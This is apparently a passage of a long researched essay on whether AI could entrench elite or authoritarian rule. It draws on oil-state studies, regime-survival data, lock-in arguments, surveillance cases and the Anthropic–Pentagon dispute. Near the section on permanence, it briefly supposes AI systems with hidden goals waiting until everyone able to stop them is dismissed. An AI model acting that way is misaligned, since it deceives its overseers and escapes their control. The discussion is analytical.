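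Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before 1980. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949, so data from most of those two centuries could show little about oil's political effects. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept less favourable contracts.

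Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Haber and Menaldo noted that most of the 53 resource-reliant states they examined eventually became more democratic. Andersen and Ross reply that this analysis lacks a control group, and that countries without oil made much more progress toward democracy over the same years.

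Their explanation fits the history of the industry, and the result holds whichever year from 1982 to 1990 they use as the dividing line. But the Cold War also ended around then, and foreign governments may have put less pressure on oil producers to reform than on other autocracies, so the cause of the 1980s change is less certain than the change itself.

Countries whose oil is running out provide another test. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries that had passed their peak production. Ten years after the peak, 33 had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the general trend among these countries, and by about 13 points where the peak came after 1980. Government revenue fell, while protests for democracy and electoral competition increased.

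The exact timing of a country's peak in oil production is hard to predict, so leaders are unlikely to have changed course in advance. This makes the study more convincing than a simple comparison between oil states and others. Andersen and colleagues still caution that other events could have coincided with the peaks, and these countries remained much less democratic than those without oil. A state that depended on AI might never reach such a peak. Drago and Laine note that AI cannot run out as oil can, and they expect it to keep improving.

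### How far the comparison with AI holds

Existing autocrats seem better able to resist democracy when their governments receive large revenues that do not come from taxpayers, and the evidence from oil supports this part of the argument fairly well. It is much weaker evidence that an established democracy would collapse, because Andersen and Ross study whether authoritarian countries become democratic, not whether democracies break down.

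It also gives only mixed support to the prediction that leaders will stop spending on the public. *The Intelligence Curse* cites Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two long-standing autocracies that each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

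Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers facing a credible threat of revolt use oil money to build a welfare state, as Oman's did. Drago and Laine object that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that threat. If so, a government funded by AI might spend little on welfare, as Equatorial Guinea's does despite its oil money. But studies of real surveillance have shown that it reduces local protest, not that it can prevent a revolution.

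Before the 1970s, when foreign companies took most of the oil profits, oil had little visible effect on democracy in the producing countries. Most governments today have no leading AI company to tax. If foreign AI replaced workers in these countries, their governments would lose tax revenue from wages and gain little from profits. The countries might become poorer and more dependent on foreign suppliers instead of becoming rentier states. Rentier state theory applies most directly to the United States and China.

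The nationalisations of the 1970s also suggest that governments can defeat very powerful companies. Seven firms had dominated the world oil industry, yet states much weaker than the United States took over their assets. An AI company might be harder to seize if the government relied on it for security and advice, as in Hadshar's story, or if the company could switch off essential services from abroad, as in "Silicon blackmail". A government that did seize one would control its income and be in much the same position as the oil states after 1980.

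Norway is the most encouraging case. It gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil and has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund, or over $300,000 per person. But it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest bureaucracy and critical newspapers, long before it found oil. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, thinks it is hard to say whether countries at a different stage of development could copy Norway. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not.

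The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its government revenue from mining, and Norway gets almost the same share from oil, but nearly three-quarters of Congolese people live in extreme poverty. The share of revenue from natural resources therefore does not by itself determine how a government treats its people. Norway's example is only partly reassuring about AI, because about 70 percent of its revenue still comes from other sources and it needs its citizens to run its hospitals, companies and army. There is not yet an example of a democracy lasting when the state needs almost nothing from its people.

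### Why citizens might keep their leverage

If many companies offer similar AI systems, or if people can download good models and run them cheaply, competition could lower prices and pass much of the benefit to customers. That would leave less profit for a rentier government to live on. Drago and Laine compare this to the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron later allowed states to arm large parts of the population, and power became less concentrated. AI could either concentrate power or spread it, depending on how much the best systems cost.

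Cheap AI would make people richer and better informed, and could help them organise, but it would not necessarily make their work valuable again. A person with an excellent AI assistant may still struggle to compete with a company that runs a million copies of the same system. Profits could also move to the owners of land, electricity and computer chips, which everyone would still need.

The vote gives citizens a more direct source of power, because each vote counts equally whatever the voter earns. Pensioners in many democracies produce little but receive a great deal from the state, partly because they vote in large numbers. A population without jobs could use elections in the same way, and could demand shares in AI companies instead of payments that a later government might stop.

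This objection is strong as long as officials count the votes honestly and losing leaders give up office. Pensioners live alongside workers who also expect elections to matter and can cause trouble if a government cancels them. If automation left people with the right to vote but unable to threaten a strike or a tax revolt, they would have to rely more on courts, soldiers and rival politicians to enforce election results.

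Owners of capital also disagree with one another. An AI company wants cheap electricity, while a power company wants to charge more for it. Retailers need customers with money, so they may support payments to the unemployed. 80,000 Hours expects many powerful people to resist extreme concentration of power because they would lose out. These rivalries give the public possible allies, as similar rivalries did in the oil states that taxed or seized foreign companies. But owners who compete for profits may still agree that none of them should pay higher taxes, and they have less reason to compete once a government merges them into one project.

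Automation may also remain partial. If AI does everything except a few essential tasks, the people who do those tasks become very valuable. A strike by the technicians who maintain data centres could then do more damage than a strike by thousands of office workers. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation begins and collapse before it is complete. Workers could keep considerable power if automation stopped in the early phase. That power would be less useful to the wider public if only a small group of technicians held it, because a government could pay them well to keep working.

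*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment might provoke unrest or new laws that slow development. It would also leave companies with fewer customers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy. Drago and Laine reply that companies could increasingly trade land, energy and computing power with one another. That might work in a fully automated economy, but most of today's companies would have to survive a long transition while still needing to sell to people.

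### How far the process has gone

American workers' share of national income had stayed near 60 percent for more than a century when Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine suggest watching for the point at which government budgets begin to look like those of oil states. By these figures, most rich countries were still far from that point. Both figures are more useful as a baseline than as a measure of AI's effects since then.

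The AI industry is already highly concentrated, as Stead and Hobbs's figures on chips and computing capacity show. A few firms could therefore capture much of the income if AI replaced large numbers of workers, but their market share is not evidence that it has. A government can depend on these companies for technology long before it depends on them for taxes, which is also the order in the Apex story.

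Labour's share of income may give little warning because, if wages rise before they collapse, it could stay high until automation is well advanced. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. A government could also publish how much of its revenue comes from its ten largest taxpayers, which would show whether it was starting to depend on a few AI companies.

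## Whether such rule would last

An elite that funds and enforces its rule with AI might look secure and still lose power within a generation. It is fairly common for authoritarian regimes to last a few decades. The Nazi regime survived only 12 years, but East Germany lasted 41, and the Communists ruled Russia for 74. China's Communist Party, in power since 1949, has already ruled longer than that. Liberia's True Whig Party governed for 102 years before a master sergeant and a few other soldiers overthrew it in 1980.

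Most dictatorships fall sooner than these famous cases. In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999), the political scientist Barbara Geddes compared dictatorships since the Second World War. Those run by a party typically outlasted those built around one person, and military regimes were the shortest-lived. This is a problem for a ruler who wants to replace his party with machines, because although a party is a source of plots, it also gives a regime a way to choose the next leader.

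Lock-in is a much stronger claim than survival for decades. If a regime has the same chance h of ending each year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)ⁿ, which falls as n grows.

| Chance of ending each year | Survives 30 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 0.3% | 91% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.03% | 99% | 97% | 74% |

A regime in the top row lasts about 33 years on average. If AI cut its yearly risk of falling to a tenth, it would probably outlive everyone who now lives under it, but it would have only a 5 percent chance of reaching 1,000 years. Real risks change from year to year, so these figures are only a guide. They show that AI could entrench an elite for a century by making the main threats rarer. For lock-in, AI would have to remove nearly all threats, including those nobody has foreseen.

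### Why totalitarian regimes ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether the short lives of the worst regimes were inherent or accidental. He defines a totalitarian government as one that tries to remake human behaviour through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. He regards ordinary authoritarian governments as much more durable.

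Caplan finds little sign that ordinary people brought totalitarian rule down. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition, and his generals favoured a less aggressive policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and both were very secure while their policies starved millions of people. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good.

In his account, a change of leader ended the terror. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's system but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. The colleagues who removed him stopped public discussion of the party's "mistakes", but as that generation aged, it became harder to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years. In 1985 they chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms snowballed. In China, Deng Xiaoping took power after Mao's death in 1976 and turned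 a totalitarian state into an authoritarian one.

Caplan thinks successors lost faith mainly because senior officials saw at first hand that people in the outside world were richer and happier. A regime could seal its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it would stop borrowing ideas and might fall so far behind that a foreign power could remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

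He admits that he has very few cases, and that the linked collapses in the Soviet bloc count as roughly one case. He also separates poor performance from lost faith too sharply. If Soviet leaders lost confidence because the West was richer, economic failure did help end the regime, by weakening officials' faith in it rather than by driving hungry crowds to revolt.

In a blog post for Econlib (2009), Caplan goes further, claiming that strict internal security and nuclear weapons could have kept Soviet communism in power forever. These measures could probably have prolonged it, but for it to last forever, every later leadership would have had to pick a hardliner. Even if each succession had a 90 percent chance of producing a hardliner, the chance of ten in a row would be only 35 percent.

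### Caplan's estimate

Caplan did not expect better surveillance to make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep a nation afraid, and the danger to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party, whom cameras do not expose. He suggested that brain scans or genetic tests might one day screen them out. He also suggested that life extension might remove the problem of succession, and thought Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had been good enough.

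The chapter mentions AI only in passing, but AI bears on both sides of the dilemma it describes. Software that reads officials' messages could partly replace brain scans as a test of loyalty. AI systems that do research could let a closed country keep innovating even if, as the National Intelligence Council expects, surveillance drives its scientists abroad. Screening would still miss some people. By most accounts Gorbachev wanted to repair Soviet socialism, so he might well have passed a loyalty test in 1985.

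To discipline the debate, Caplan guessed that there is a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 years. His estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 percent if only one country remains. If cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality becomes available, his estimate is 3 percent if parents are free to decide how to use it, and 10 percent if the government regulates it extensively.

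His estimate therefore depends more on political unification than on technology. His numbers also imply at most a 20 percent chance that the world ends up with a single country, since 25 percent of anything larger would exceed 5 percent. No world government has ever existed, so he had no past cases from which to calculate these figures. His estimate also concerns something far more extreme than most scenarios of elite rule. An elite could rule one country for a century without being totalitarian or governing anyone else.

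### Goals that outlive the people who set them

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, counts lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says it is supported only by informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, not by an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives a much fuller argument.

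One argument that such rule could last starts from the fact that computers can preserve information almost perfectly. A written constitution also survives for centuries, but each generation of judges reads it differently. With artificial general intelligence, an institution could store both the text and the mind that interprets it. If officials disagreed about what a founder wanted, they could restart an AI system from its original copy and ask it. They could also compare the systems in daily use with that copy and replace any whose goals had drifted.

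An example shows why they expect storage to be reliable. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies of its founding AI in different places, each copy has a 1 percent chance of corruption in a given year, and engineers repair the damaged copies every January. The chance of losing all ten in one year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. This assumes that the copies fail independently, and it excludes faults in the original design, which all ten would share from the start.

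Because preserving a goal does not enforce it, Finnveden and colleagues imagine AI systems also doing the institution's work, including its defence. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to protect itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, without needing loyal heirs. The disruptions they still consider possible are mostly on a cosmic scale, such as an encounter with an alien civilisation.

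Finnveden and colleagues' claim that lock-in would be technically feasible rests on three demanding assumptions. Developers must build AI that can do essentially all the work people do, they must be able to make it reliably pursue the goals they choose, and one institution must become too strong for anyone to challenge. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that anyone will attempt lock-in, and their main case does not cover a single country with armed rivals.

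### Surveillance built for protection

People might have good reasons to build much of the machinery for lock-in. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. In one of Bostrom's examples, anyone can build a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. Civilisation could not survive in that world if even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and did not fear punishment.

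Bostrom argues that only extremely effective preventive policing could stop such people. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. When the AI detects something suspicious, it relays the recording to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world economic output.

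The system would need few people to run it. If 8 billion people wore the tag, the software referred one in every thousand of them to an officer each day, and each case took ten minutes, about 167,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle the load. That is less than twice the Stasi's staff, for a population 500 times the size of East Germany's.

Bostrom acknowledges that the same system could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion. He also thinks some of these dangers would call for strong global governance, because one country that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger all the others. But a world government captured by a harmful ideology or interest group might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

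A government that waited for clear evidence of a black ball could be too late, because the system would take many years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. It could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom concedes that even a standby system may make oppression more likely. He does not say whether the protection is worth the risk, and he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

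Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could become the rationale for a world government, which he considers the most likely route to permanent tyranny. His argument is compatible with Bostrom's, which depends on whether there is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody knows whether one exists. If one does, Caplan accepts that a small chance of tyranny could be the lesser evil. If none exists, people would have built the most powerful instrument of control in history without needing it.

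### How regimes end, with and without AI

The table compares a country where AI helps human officials with one where it does nearly all of their work, including policing and defence.

| How the regime ends | AI helps officials | AI does nearly all their work |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the leader | Leaves it: a successor can still change course | Removes it as a threat to the leader's goals, if the AI keeps enforcing them and no successor can alter it |
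| Split in the elite | Weakens it: plots are easier to detect, but rivals still command people | Weakens it further; removes it only if one person controls every system |
| Popular revolt | Weakens it: police find organisers sooner | Nearly removes it: strikers have no work to withhold, and no soldiers can change sides |
| Economic failure | Leaves it: the state still needs workers, taxes and imported chips | Weakens it: living standards can collapse without stopping the machines |
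| Defeat in war | Leaves it: rivals have AI too | Leaves it, unless no serious rival remains |
| Reform from above | Leaves it, apart from some screening of candidates | Leaves it while any person can change the AI's instructions |

AI has its clearest effect on revolt, but uprisings and public pressure to democratise together account for only about a fifth of the removals of dictators that Svolik counted. If AI prevented all of these and changed nothing else, a ruler's risk of unconstitutional removal would fall by about a fifth. The risk could fall further if insiders often move against a ruler because they fear a revolt, since preventing revolts would give them less reason to act.

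A regime can also survive the removal of its leader. The Soviet party governed for 27 years after it dismissed Khrushchev. An elite that wants to protect its collective rule may therefore be right to keep the power to dismiss its leader, even though the leader would like to use AI to take that power away. A leader who did so might be safer but make the regime more fragile, because nobody could correct his worst mistakes.

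The effect of economic failure is harder to judge. A fully automated state might survive conditions that would have caused mass protests in any earlier state. But if the failure shut down its data centres, its police and army would stop working the same day, whereas a human army can still operate after a month without pay.

### Objections to decades of rule

Foreign rivals are the most serious obstacle over this period. When Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest, Caplan replied that modern communications would prevent that country from keeping its monopoly long enough to do so. Nuclear weapons protect a regime from invasion, but they also stop it from conquering the freer countries its own officials compare it with.

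A country might instead outgrow its rivals. 80,000 Hours considers this possible if one actor keeps a monopoly on advanced AI and grows faster than everyone else for long enough. A country with a quarter of the world economy whose output grew 10 percent a year relative to the rest of the world's would need about 60 years to reach 99 percent of world output. During that time, other countries could copy its technology, form alliances or cut off its supplies.

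Repression could also slow innovation, which matters most while a regime has rivals. A regime that imprisons its independent scientists may notice little effect for ten years and then find that its neighbours have better weapons.

Technical failure is a practical worry for any regime that has dismissed the people who could take over from the machines. A fault in a shared model could disable the police, the tax office and the army at once. Careful rulers could keep reserves and use several different models. But those reserves would include people who know how to run the country without the machines, and those people would regain some of the leverage that automation removed.

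These objections don't make decades of rule unlikely. Communist parties in Russia and China ruled for decades using paper files, despite foreign rivals and frequent economic failure. The objections are stronger against the idea that AI would make a regime safe enough to ignore its neighbours and its own officials.

### Objections to permanence

Even a small yearly risk adds up over centuries. If AI ended every domestic threat but left a 0.3 percent yearly chance of defeat in war, the regime would probably last a century but would be very unlikely to last a millennium. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and 80,000 Hours lists the absence of external threats among the reasons why extreme concentration might be irreversible. Rivalry and lost innovation would then no longer count against permanence. The case for permanence therefore depends heavily on one power first taking control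 of the whole world, which no country has come close to doing.

AI that stays the same may also stop being useful. Systems that run a state for centuries will have to learn as they meet situations their designers never imagined, and learning can change how they interpret their goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose checking them against preserved original versions, but a version from 2040 might not understand the disputes of 2540 well enough to notice that anything had gone wrong.

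The rulers would also have to decide who may change the instructions. If a leader keeps that power, his successors will inherit it, and one of them may turn out to be a reformer like Gorbachev. He could give up the power to avoid that risk, but then he couldn't correct his own mistakes and would have to trust that he had described his wishes perfectly the first time. Many rulers would probably keep the power and hope for loyal heirs. Lock-in by design therefore requires an unusual autocrat, who cares more about making his system permanent than about staying in command.

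A secure elite might also lose interest in repression. 80,000 Hours points out that an elite certain to stay in power would no longer have a rational motive to restrict speech or torture dissidents, though it could still act out of spite or fanaticism. Such rule might be mild enough for a later generation of the elite to share power again. Its mildness might also make it last longer, because fewer people would risk anything to end it.

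All of these possibilities assume that the AI obeys. 80,000 Hours suggests that fear of disobedience might discourage people from using AI to seize power. A ruler who wanted permanent rule would fear this most, because he would have to let AI systems control the army and the police and interpret his wishes, even after his death. If the systems had goals of their own, they could wait to act until he had dismissed everyone capable of stopping them. The resulting order might be very stable, but the elite would no longer control it.

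## How it could begin in a democracy, and what stands in the way

Without staging a coup, an elected government can acquire most of the tools it would need to control its opponents. It starts by collecting data for ordinary purposes, such as finding stolen cars, checking welfare claims or enforcing immigration law. Officials link the databases to save time, and other agencies ask to use them. If the courts, auditors and legislators who supervise the system lose power or stop paying attention, an incumbent can search the same records for critics. Every step before the last may have honest supporters and real benefits, so the process is hard to recognise at the time.

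### Ordinary systems, new uses

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems: licence-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, a welfare-fraud system in Amsterdam, a payment system in the Moscow metro, the policing platform in Xinjiang, and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to identify targets in Gaza. They traced each system through ten stages, from the original idea through purchasing, testing and oversight to its current use, with sources that included audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and interviews. In both democracies and autocracies, they found features that help a government coerce people or escape scrutiny. They had expected these features to vary significantly with the type of regime.

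Moscow's facial recognition system, Sfera, is the clearest case of a system being used beyond its original purpose. The city introduced it so that passengers could pay for the metro with their faces. By 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Other residents who had previously protested reported that police arrested them shortly before big public holidays, when no protest had begun. A 2022 Russian law restricts how organisations handle biometric data but exempts the police and the security services. Sfera shows how a convenience can become a police tool, but it is weak evidence of how a democracy would reach that point, because Russia was already an autocracy.

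The American case is harder to recognise because nobody is in charge of it. Flock Safety, a private company, has licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. The businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens who buy the cameras own the data, and they face weaker oversight than the police. According to Sania and colleagues, informal sharing between these owners and law enforcement has given federal agencies a way around state laws that restrict access. Officers have to enter a reason for each search, but the reason is often too vague for an auditor to check. A city council can cancel its contract, but the rest of the network keeps running.

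Human review can also become a formality. Israeli officials said that analysts verified the targets that Lavender suggested, but investigative reports found that some analysts spent only 20 seconds confirming that a target was male, even though the system had an error margin of 10 percent.

The study is more useful for identifying weaknesses than for showing how often they lead to authoritarian rule. Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documentation, several of them already controversial, and left features that might prevent abuse for later research. Their cases suggest that democracies differ most from authoritarian states in those features. Amsterdam's system, SlimmeCheck, wrongly flagged welfare applicants more often if they were not Dutch or had a non-Western nationality. The city published the results of its trial, whereas the Xinjiang authorities have not disclosed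 the results of their pilot. After a series of bias audits, Amsterdam shut SlimmeCheck down, and it is the only one of the six systems that officials have formally dismantled.

The United States has taken some of the early steps. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another, with the stated aim of reducing waste and fraud. The following month, the tax authority agreed to let immigration officers request taxpayers' addresses, and opponents challenged the agreement in court. Some oversight has also weakened. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance, leaving it without a quorum. These changes would make it easier to use the data against political opponents, though they don't prove that anyone plans to do so.

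### A crackdown imagined for the United States

In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026), a journalist who worked on Edward Snowden's documents for the *Guardian*, describes what the last step might look like. In his scenario, the White House sends immigration agents into another Democratic city, or federal "observers" to polling stations, and residents organise to resist. The government has prepared and knows who they are before they reach the street. Ball invented some parts of this scenario, but others already exist.

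| Step | What already exists | What Ball imagines |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the organisers | Commercial data that can link an anonymous account to a name and address | Agencies match protest accounts against this data as people post |
| Read their plans | Language models that can hold a convincing conversation | The FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that gain entry to private Signal and Telegram groups |
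| Follow them | Networks of licence-plate cameras, and facial recognition | Software alerts officers when a chosen person crosses a police line |
| Arrest them | Laws against conspiracy and obstructing officers | Mass arrests on charges prepared in advance |

Ball's strongest evidence that surveillance has changed is a comparison with the Snowden period, when the National Security Agency collected far more data than it could analyse. When Congress asked for successes, the agency could point only to a case involving a single donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab. Language models remove much of that limit on analysis. After interviewing current and former police, intelligence and AI company staff, Ball concludes that all-pervasive surveillance now depends only on policy and budgets.

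That goes further than his evidence. He gives no example of a government running all these parts together, and components that work separately can fail when combined. Mass arrests would also require officers, prosecutors, judges and juries to cooperate. But his scenario avoids the biggest technical weakness of mass surveillance, the difficulty of finding a few organisers among millions of people, because the government starts with accounts that are already posting details of protests.

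### What the law forbids and what it leaves open

The European Union has some of the most specific rules. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned several practices that would help a government control its opponents. They include:

- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV
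- using biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or political opinions

The Act also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. The rules for recorded footage are looser, so police could still identify people the day after a demonstration. The word "solely" leaves another gap, because a crime prediction that also uses objective facts about a person's conduct may be legal.

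The Act's largest gap is national security. It does not apply to systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company runs them. A government that wanted to watch an opposition movement could call it a security threat and use a separate system. National constitutions and European human rights law would still apply, but they protect people only if the government obeys judges. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, whom police identified using the metro's cameras. By then Russia had left the human rights convention that the court enforces.

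In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, so the police usually need a warrant to search someone's home or phone. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where investigators had obtained 127 days of one man's movements without a warrant, the Supreme Court extended that protection to location records held by phone companies. But the case concerned records that the government had compelled a company to hand over, and federal agencies have taken the view that they can buy similar records from data brokers without a warrant, as any other customer could. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in April 2024, but the Senate did not take it up.

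AI makes that gap more important. A broker's file of a million phones is of limited use to an agency whose staff have time to study only a few hundred. If software can go through the whole file and match it with social media accounts and licence plates, the agency can learn where most people in a city sleep, worship and meet from a series of lawful purchases.

People also need to know about surveillance before they can challenge it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a case brought by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their messages. The programme was secret, so they had little chance of showing this.

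Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. Their correspondence with Americans enters the same database, which the FBI can search for Americans by name. According to a court opinion released in 2023, the FBI broke its own rules by searching for 133 people arrested in connection with the protests of 2020 and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. This is a documented case of the FBI using foreign intelligence data to look up protesters and political donors, although it does not show that a president ordered the searches.

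When Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, it banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, and required the FBI's deputy director to approve searches about elected officials and political organisations. The deputy director works inside the executive branch, so this rule offers the least protection when the executive wants the search. Congress also widened the range of businesses the government can compel to help, which now includes many that merely have access to communications equipment. A proposal to require a warrant for most searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The renewal ran for only two years, which brought the argument back to Congress in 2026.

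### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Because the law leaves so much open, it matters a great deal whether an AI supplier permits every lawful use or forbids some. That was the issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The defence department accepted these terms at first. It granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

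That autumn the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It told officials that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

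The government objected partly over who should decide. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Under secretary Emil Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, filed a brief supporting the government. The institute argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

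On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

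By then, OpenAI had announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. The Information, a technology news site, published what it said was a memo to staff from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The memo dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". OpenAI was a competitor that had just gained from Anthropic's exclusion, so Amodei's opinion is weak evidence of how good those safeguards were. Software that blocks forbidden uses could restrain a government better than a written promise, but only if officials cannot switch it off or replace it.

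### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the rulings differ partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

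| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic pose one? | No: the company was open about its limits and could not alter or shut down a model after delivery | Yes: it trains restrictions into Claude, which counts as manipulating the product |
| Why did the government act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused the contract terms |
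| Result | Overturns that designation and the wider boycott | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and ban it from contractors' Pentagon work |

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the company's motives were irrelevant. On free speech, Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation, as the court did, to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and not to anything it said. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

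On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks the judges relied too much on a dictionary and too little on the threats Congress had in mind. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the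 executive.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own work, but the company can still sell to other agencies and to contractors for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

### A contract as a limit on the state

The case shows a basic weakness of contractual limits, which can depend on the honesty of the officials they are meant to restrain. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its policy. If officials had used the model for mass surveillance, the company might have learned of it only from a leak.

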